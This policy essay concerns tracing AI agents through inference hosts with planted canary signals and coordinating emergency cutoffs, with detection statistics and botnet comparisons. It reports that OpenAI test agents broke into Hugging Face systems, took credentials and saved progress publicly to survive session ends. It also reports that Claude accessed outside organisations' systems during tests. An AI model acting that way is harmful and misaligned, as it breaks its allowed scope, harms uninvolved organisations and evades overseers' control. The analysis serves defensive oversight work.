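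OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline after agents had overloaded it, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face about the announced intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

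OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July. A new alert the day before had led OpenAI's staff to an account at another company, where the agents had stored files. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its evidence also included the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

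This was nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production machines and a week after their last recorded action. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, but its staff saw no connection to Hugging Face until the two companies compared credentials.

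Most cases would be harder to trace than OpenAI's, because OpenAI was investigating its own agents, had detailed logs and cooperated. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at the University of Oxford, suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that other companies might have been less forthcoming.

An operator can also search for victims who have not complained. After the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), this happened in six runs, the earliest in April. In one case, a software package that Claude had published ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. A provider that hosts open-weight models could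 not easily review its customers' agents this way, because it wouldn't know which systems each agent was allowed to use.

### Planting a signal for the host to find

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through a few exact strings that happened to appear in both companies' records. The protocol that Chocron and colleagues published in May 2026, and later revised, creates such a match on purpose. They call the planted signal a canary. In the romance scam described earlier, the protocol would work like this:

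1. The woman reports the scam to an authority, such as a police agency or a company that the hosts have agreed to deal with. Victims can't send requests to hosts themselves, which limits the number of searches and makes abuse of the system easier to trace.
2. The authority adds a distinctive signal to her next message, such as an invented booking reference, and records when she sends it.
3. The agent's program adds her message to its record and sends the record to the host. The host's log now contains the signal and the account that sent it.
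4. The authority asks each participating host to search its log for a short period around that time.
5. A host that finds the signal reviews the match. It can then act against the account itself or give the account's details to the authority, as the law allows.

If nobody can write to the agent directly, the authority has to put the signal where the agent will go next. In a break-in, the signal could be a file on the victim's network that records when someone opens it. The agent's next location is easy to predict if it keeps fetching the same page, but not if it picks its targets by type. Chocron and colleagues have not fully tested this version of the protocol.

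The agents at Hugging Face were looking for the solutions to a benchmark, so a fake solutions file containing a unique string would have been good bait. But OpenAI would have found the string only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

A signal can be an exact string, which the host finds with a text search. It can also be based on meaning, such as a habit of speech, a topic or the style of a web page, and the host then needs a classifier to recognise it. A single meaning-based signal, such as an angry tone, can also appear in many unrelated conversations, so the authority plants several and the host counts a match only if enough of them appear together. Operators can weaken either kind of signal by altering what the agent reads, but this can also badly impair the agent. In one test, it cut the share of tasks solved from 51% to 9%.

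### Detection rates, false matches and search costs

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. For conversation, they had a Qwen model write chats and forum threads for 42 scenarios, half of them harmless and half malicious. For browsing, they planted signals in 10,000 real web pages. For hacking, they had a small Qwen model attack 15 practice websites. The table gives results for unaltered text.

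| Setting | Signals planted | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1 exact string | 1 | About 100% | About 0% |
| Chats | 20 by meaning | 7 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 by meaning | 3 | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking (revised paper) | 7 by meaning | 5 | 100% | 3.8% |

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the detector setting for the hacking result after seeing how each setting performed. With a much stricter setting, false matches fell to 0.1%, but the detector found only 72% of the marked sessions.

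Exact strings can also get lost on web pages, because many agents' programs clean up a page before the model reads it. These programs often removed strings hidden in the page's code, but strings in the visible text usually survived. Each type of visible string reached the model more than 60% of the time, even with the harshest cleaning method tested.

A false-match rate of 1% is high for a service with many users. On 27 November, agents on OpenRouter used enough tokens for about 3 million average conversations. If each lasted twenty minutes, a ten-minute search window would overlap with about 60,000 of them. At 1%, the search would return 600 unrelated conversations along with the scammer's. Reviewing them would cost $3,000 for one case, assuming, as before, that each takes ten minutes of staff time at a cost of $5. The web result, with no false matches in 7,000 pages, is still statistically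 compatible with a rate of about 25 in 60,000.

The authority could reduce this number by sending a second marked message the next day. If chance matches were independent, only about six of the 600 innocent accounts would match again, but in practice more would, because someone whose conversations naturally contain the signals would probably match both times. Chocron and colleagues expect the host to rank the candidates and have staff review them, not to close accounts automatically. A random string avoids most of this review, since almost no innocent conversation would contain it.

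The search should take little computing power. Chocron and colleagues searched between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions for exact strings and found that search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching text stored as tokens, the form in which the model reads it, was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters. They don't report how long a search would take on a host's real logs. But because an agent resends its whole record with each request, the host needs to read only the latest prompt in each conversation. For 60,000 conversations of average length, those prompts total about 20 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server.

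### Searching thirty hosts and a router

Chocron and colleagues include hosted open-weight models in the protocol's scope and name OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples. An agent on a popular open-weight model could be using any of about thirty hosts. The number of queries needed to trace it depends on how many hosts serve the model and on which companies know who the customer is.

| How the agent buys inference | Most queries needed | Who has to answer |
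|---|---|---|
| An account at a known host | 1 | That host |
| An account at one of thirty hosts | 30 | Each host, until one finds the signal |
| A router that stores no text | 31 | The hosts search, then the router identifies the account |
| An app that uses the router without labelling its users | 32 | The hosts, the router and the app's developer |
| A router that checks prompts as they arrive | 1 | The router |

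These figures assume that investigators know which model the agent uses, but a scam victim could rarely tell them. If they don't know the model, investigators might have to ask most of the 131 hosts that OpenRouter counts.

If the message went through a router, whoever is tracing the agent also has to ask the router which account sent it, because the hosts don't know who the router's customers are. If that account belongs to a chatbot app with thousands of users, the app's developer also has to identify the user who sent the message.

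OpenRouter could do the whole search itself by checking passing prompts for the string. It already screens requests for child sexual abuse material, so it has some of the necessary software. Like the earlier search for the fake man's name, a live check would work even with hosts that store nothing, as long as the conversation is still going. Without a live check, the search would depend on the hosts' logs. If 17 of the thirty hosts kept nothing, in line with the share on OpenRouter in the spring, and the agent stayed with one host chosen at random, there would be a 43% chance that its host had a log to search.

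An agent that switched hosts between calls would be easier to find, because each new host would receive its whole record, including the signal. If it picked one of the thirty hosts at random for each call, then after ten calls there would be a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 13 hosts with logs had received the signal. This wouldn't work if the agent's program had summarised the older part of the record and dropped the signal. If the agent had a direct account at each host, the search might find only some of those accounts.

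Investigators could send all thirty queries at once, so the search would take only as long as the slowest answer they needed. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administering several clusters in under 13 hours. A search that took a day would have come too late to prevent this, but it could still help stop a romance scam that lasts for weeks.

Some hosts may not answer. The protocol relies on hosts that have already agreed to trust the authority, search honestly and keep the investigation secret from the customer. DeepSeek and Tencent, which served 29% of OpenRouter's tokens on 27 November, might not make such an agreement with an American police agency. If the agent runs on its operator's own hardware, there is no host to ask.

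### Privacy objections to log searches

A host has to search thousands of innocent customers' conversations to find one scammer. American courts have dealt with a similar search, in which Denver police asked Google who had looked up the address of a house before an arson attack that killed five people. In 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether such searches are lawful in general.

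This objection is weaker for random strings than for meaning-based signals. A search for an invented booking reference reveals almost nothing about people whose conversations don't contain it. But searching by meaning requires classifying everyone's conversations by topic or manner, and the host's staff may then read hundreds of innocent ones.

A government could also misuse exact strings by putting one in an article on a dissident website, then asking hosts which accounts had sent it to a model. The search would identify people who had asked an AI assistant to summarise the article. Chocron and colleagues' safeguard is that hosts accept only authenticated requests from registered authorities and keep records that others can audit. The protection this gives depends on which authorities a host registers, and a host may have little choice about registering its own government.

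### Identifiers that agents carry

A host could instead give each account a code that reveals the host's name but not the customer's, and the agent's program would attach it to every web request. A website flooded by the price-watching agent could then send the code to the right host, making one query instead of thirty. If the customer used a router, the router could issue the code.

Part of the technology already exists. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets a bot sign its web requests so that a website can check which company they come from. The signature identifies whoever holds the signing key, who may not be the host that supplies the model.

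Identifiers would work best for tracing careless operators, who have no reason to remove them. Hosts can't enforce the use of identifiers, because the agent's own program sends the web requests and the host never sees them. An identifier probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, since the agents reached it through someone else's sandbox.

The main privacy objection is that websites could use a permanent code to follow a person's agent from one site to another, much as advertisers use cookies. Someone whose agent looked up a disease on one site and compared insurance on another might not want the two companies to connect the visits. Using a different code for each website would prevent this if only the issuer could link the codes to an account. But the issuer would need to keep a list of those links, which a court or a thief could obtain. With the canary protocol, agents don't have to identify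 themselves to every site they visit, and a search happens only after someone reports harm.

### Abuse reports shared between companies

Companies could also share what they find after an attack. If Hugging Face had sent other AI companies the server name and storage account in its evidence on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day instead of four days later. This assumes Hugging Face had found both by then. IST notes that the disclosures of this summer's incidents varied in detail and asks what a standard form should contain. For attribution, the most useful entries would be exact strings and times that other companies could check against their own logs.

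Other industries already have such arrangements. US law protects banks from certain lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering. Under a programme called Lantern, technology companies including Meta and Discord exchange details of accounts involved in the sexual exploitation of children.

Hosts of open-weight models would often have less to share, because they can't identify customers who come through a router. They could share the text of a scam, which might help other hosts recognise the same agent, but that text would contain the victims' private messages. Sharing a hash of a distinctive phrase would expose less, but it would match only that exact phrase.

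Shared reports about customers could also spread one host's mistake to all the others. If a host wrongly reported a security researcher who had been analysing malicious code, the researcher could lose access at thirty companies without learning who had reported them or what the evidence was. Hosts could reduce this risk by sharing evidence instead of conclusions, so that each checks its own logs before acting, and by telling customers about a report once the investigation is over.

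## Cutting off an agent population at many hosts at once

Tracing one agent leads to one account, but an emergency could involve many thousands of agents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Sceptics reply that the agents in this summer's incidents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. In either case, hosts would need to stop many accounts before the agents could move.

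Suppose 100,000 copies of one agent are breaking into banks and hospitals. They run on the same open-weight model, which twenty hosts sell access to, and each copy uses as many tokens a day as the $11.50 task priced earlier. Together they use about a trillion tokens a day.

### The steps of an emergency cutoff

| Step | Who could do it today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Victims, security companies, and hosts that screen prompts | A body that collects victims' reports and recognises the same agents in them |
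| Identify the accounts or the model | Hosts and routers that can search prompts | An authority whose search requests all the hosts have agreed to answer |
| Decide on a cutoff | Each seller for its own customers, and governments for companies within their reach | Anyone who can decide for all twenty hosts |
| Notify hosts and routers | Anyone with the sellers' abuse contacts | Contacts who answer at night, and a way to prove that a notice is genuine |
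| Act | Each host and router | Practice in acting at the same moment |
| Check whether the agents return | Hosts, routers, GPU sellers and victims | A duty to look, and logs at hosts that store nothing |

Someone has to judge when scattered incidents amount to an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven warning signs, including deception and taking resources without permission, and a scale from 0 to 5. IST put this summer's incidents at Level 2. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and few ways to contain the harm remain, so hosts would have to act before then. Level 4, which includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, is a more useful trigger. But the seven signs describe AI that escapes its operator's control, so agents that obey a criminal might show few of them.

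Identifying a population could be easier than tracing a single agent, because copies of one program probably share their instructions. A host could search incoming prompts for a distinctive sentence from those instructions and find hundreds of accounts at once. An operator who expected this could have each copy reword its instructions.

The decision is harder because nobody has authority over all the hosts. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the US bill described earlier, would let the Department of Homeland Security order anything from suspending one account to shutting down a model. But it would not cover most open-weight hosts, and each order would bind only one company.

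The department could give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". One kind of incident is conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and that "a developer or operator" did not intend. A deliberate attack might not qualify, because the hacker operating the agents intended it, even though the model's developer did not.

A notice to hosts needs some proof of origin, because a forged one could get a competitor's accounts closed. Hosts would also have to keep looking for the agents after the cutoff. According to IST, the agents that broke into Hugging Face saved their progress on public text-sharing and file-sharing sites, so a new session could continue where an old one had ended. Closing an account does not delete these notes or the agent's program, so the whole population could resume work as soon as it found another source of inference.

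### Account, payer, model or data centre

| Scope | Speed | Reach | Harm to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Seconds, once a seller has decided | One seller, or every host behind a router | Other people and programs that use the account |
| Payer | Minutes at one seller, and longer across several | Every account that uses the same card or wallet, if sellers compare records | Owners of stolen cards, and customers of an intermediary that pays for many users |
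| Whole model | Hours at one company, and as long as the slowest host takes across all of them | Every customer of that model, but no other model | Everyone who relies on the model |
| Data centre | Minutes to hours, if its operator cooperates | Every model on its machines, including privately run copies | Every customer in the building, including those who don't use AI |

Closing accounts does the least harm, but someone has to find every account. Cutting off a payer also stops accounts that nobody has linked to the attack yet, but it fails if the operator has given each agent its own wallet.

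If hosts stop serving a model entirely, they don't have to find the agents' accounts. But if the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which averaged about 15 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in late November, they would account for 7% of its traffic, and the hosts would stop about 13 harmless tokens for every token the agents used. The agents might also have a second model ready. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and asked Claude Code to help find places to sell it.

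Shutting down a data centre could stop a host that ignores every request. Barnett and colleagues call this relatively straightforward when the AI runs only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they think a shutdown may be impossible. Their options for further research include switching off parts of the power grid and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Either measure could do more harm than many of the attacks it would stop.

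Most agents that buy inference fall between these two cases. Their programs may run on 100,000 hijacked home computers while the model runs in a data centre. Inference hosts could stop such a population without finding any of the home computers, unless those computers could run a good enough model themselves.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment that would let UK ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs, when a security failure poses a catastrophic risk (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* objects that modern AI applications rarely stay in one facility.

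The UK government rejected the "kill switch" idea in September because the same models would remain available in other countries, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong for purchased inference, since none of the 52 hosts that OpenRouter labelled by country in May was British. It is weaker if the model is running in a British data centre, where a shutdown would at least force the agents to move.

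### The chance that one host stays open

Let *p* be the probability that a host closes the agents' accounts in time, and suppose that each of *h* hosts succeeds or fails independently. They all succeed with probability *p*ʰ, so at least one fails with probability 1 − *p*ʰ. With twenty hosts that are each 95% reliable, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each host is 99% reliable, it is still 18%. To get it down to 5%, each host would have to be 99.7% reliable.

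An open host helps the agents only if they can reach it, either through a router or through an account of their own. In the first three arrangements in the table, a neutral router passes requests to any host that will take them.

| Arrangement | Chance that the agents keep a source of inference |
|---|---|
| Twenty hosts, each 95% reliable | 64% |
| Twenty hosts, each 99% reliable | 18% |
| Nineteen hosts at 99%, and one at 50% | 59% |
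| One router that is 95% reliable, and no other accounts | 5% |
| Two such routers | 10% |
| One such router, and direct accounts with three hosts that are 95% reliable | 19% |

As in the earlier calculation, the router's decision matters most. The third row shows how much one reluctant host can matter. An organiser with limited time should spend it on that host, or on getting the router to drop it, instead of making nineteen reliable hosts slightly more reliable.

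Independence is still a simplification, because hosts often succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all twenty hosts depend on one notice that has a 95% chance of arriving in time. The chance that any host stays open is only 5%, but if the notice fails, all twenty stay open. The average number of open hosts is one, the same as when the hosts are independent.

Spare capacity limits how many agents a single open host can supply. The fifteenth-largest host on OpenRouter served about 610 billion tokens on 27 November. If a host of that size could add a fifth to its output, it could supply about 11,600 of the 100,000 agents. After a whole-model cutoff, it would also receive requests from the model's ordinary customers. If it shared its spare capacity evenly across 15 trillion tokens of demand, it could supply only about 800 agents, though even that many could do serious damage in a hospital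 network. The agents would probably get more capacity in practice, because many ordinary customers would switch to another model.

Whether a host acts "in time" depends on how quickly the agents can switch. Suppose each host closes the accounts at a random moment in the 24 hours after the notice. The average host acts after 12 hours, but the last one acts after about 23. An agent that always moved to a random open host would move only 2.6 times on average. If each move took ten minutes because the agent had to open an account, it would lose 26 minutes of work, compared with a few seconds if it used a router's fallback.

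If all the hosts acted in the same minute, neither agent would have another host to switch to. Hosts that act early do little to stop agents with fallback, and they alert the operator, who could use the hours before the other hosts act to rent GPUs and load the model. It may be better for the quick hosts to wait until the slow ones are ready, although the attack would continue in the meantime.

### Controls that need a willing host

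Ansari rates twenty controls that companies or regulators could apply while a model is running. Six monitor its use, seven verify what the monitoring shows, and seven restrict what customers can do. For fifteen of them, at least one major company already sells or operates the underlying technology. One of the fifteen is an off-switch, which includes procedures to slow down, suspend or terminate a customer's service and to retire a model.

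Ansari also judges each of the twenty controls against opponents with low, medium and state-level capability. Thirteen are adequate against a customer with few resources, six against a moderately capable one, and three against a state. None is adequate when the state runs the model itself, and seventeen fail outright because the state's machines are outside the platforms where companies apply these controls.

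The other three offer partial protection: proof from encrypted hardware of which software is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. That assessment seems too generous to rate limits. Ansari argues that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. But an intelligence service running its own agents doesn't need to sell anything.

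The ratings are also less informative about small hosts of open-weight models, since they rest on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. They depend partly on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. In an emergency, hosts can use the off-switch against their customers, but outsiders cannot use it against a host that refuses to take part.

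### Plans and exercises

Exercises so far have concentrated on the developers of closed models and on politics. IST ran two exercises, in April and June 2025, about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises. According to Curi, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also planning for the public revolt that might follow a catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. These executives see downloadable models as a serious obstacle to any attempt to shut AI down.

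None of these exercises, as IST and Curi describe them, had twenty competing hosts act together on one notice. Sobel's amendment would have gone further by requiring data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep secure channels to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The government's own amendment, from 19 October, is about learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

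Even a small exercise for hosts could be useful. An organiser could run a harmless agent on accounts at twenty hosts, send out a notice one night without warning, and time how long each host takes to close the account. The results would replace the assumed values of *p* with measured ones.

### What happened when companies tried this against botnets

Security companies have more experience cutting off hijacked computers. A botnet's machines usually wait for instructions from servers that criminals control, so taking down those servers can disable the machines even if nobody has removed the malware from them. Agents depend on hosts in a similar way.

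In October 2020, Microsoft obtained an American court order against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft worked with security and telecoms companies, including ESET, Lumen, NTT and Symantec, and with hosting companies around the world. They disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified. TrickBot's operators tried to add 59 more, and the companies disabled all but one. By 18 October, about a week after Microsoft announced the operation, the companies had taken down 120 of 128 servers.

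That 94% success rate is close to the 95% assumed above, but TrickBot survived. In November 2021, its infected machines helped revive Emotet, another botnet, which police from eight countries had taken down that January. TrickBot's operators shut down its servers themselves in early 2022.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, its early versions generated a list of 250 domains to check for instructions. Researchers worked out the algorithm, so they could register or block the domains before the worm's authors used them. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. The coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group.

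The attackers responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day from 1 April, using more than a hundred countries' domain endings. Within weeks, the group persuaded registries in most of those countries to cooperate. Each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 domains, so a single missed domain could have reached 1% of the machines that day. The blocking largely worked, but the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and in April the attackers used this to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. The group kept blocking domains for years, and nearly a million computers were still infected six years later.

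These cases suggest that competitors and foreign registries can cooperate quickly when they share an exact list of what to block. They also show that a nearly complete blockade can fail if a second route stays open. For agents, that route could be a rented GPU or a different model.

The comparison understates the harm to innocent users. TrickBot's servers were used mainly for crime, and hardly anyone had a legitimate use for Conficker's random domain names, whereas a host's machines serve thousands of ordinary customers. The group fighting Conficker also knew in advance which domains the worm would try, while nobody has a complete list of the hosts an agent might use. Agents are easier to disable in one respect, because they need inference for every step, while an infected computer could send spam for a long time on a few old instructions.

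### Objections to an emergency cutoff

A hurried search would flag some of the wrong accounts. Searching a day's agent conversations on OpenRouter by meaning would flag 100,000 harmful conversations and, at the 1% false-match rate used in the tracing example, about 29,000 innocent ones. If each conversation took ten minutes to review, 500 reviewers would need 43 hours without a break to check them all. In an emergency, hosts would have to suspend accounts first and review them later.

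Lieu's bill would reduce the harm by having the department consider milder measures, such as slowing an account down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours of an order, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court cancel an order or award compensation. Both proposals give these rights to the companies that run the systems, not to their customers. The shop whose price-watching agent had stopped would still depend on its contract with the host or router. Hosts could protect it better by letting each suspension expire after two days unless a reviewer renewed it.

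Antitrust law is another constraint, because an agreement among competitors not to serve someone can be an illegal boycott. The worry is reasonable for hosts, since the largest ones could label a reseller that undercuts their prices as abusive and cut off its supply. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Hosts would therefore be safer sharing evidence and deciding separately whether to act, but they would then find it harder to act in the same minute. A government order to each host would largely solve this problem.

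Officials could misuse government orders for political ends, for example by calling a protest group's agents an emergency or threatening a company that had criticised the government. Smith (2026) makes a related complaint in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* about a British government clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Sobel's amendment would limit the power to catastrophic risks and require ministers to explain each order to Parliament within seven days. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. Its definition of an incident also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", with no minimum level of harm, so an administration could use the power after a minor malfunction.

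A cutoff could also interrupt essential services that use the same model. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, which Ortutay connects to the world's dependence on a few providers. Lieu's bill would require the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* suggests that businesses may need a second model ready.

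A router that moved the hospital to a backup model would move the agents there too. To keep only the hospital running, hosts could prepare a list of verified customers before an emergency and serve only them while it lasted. An attacker who had stolen the hospital's key would also stay connected, and the student who never gave a name would lose access, at least until the emergency ended.
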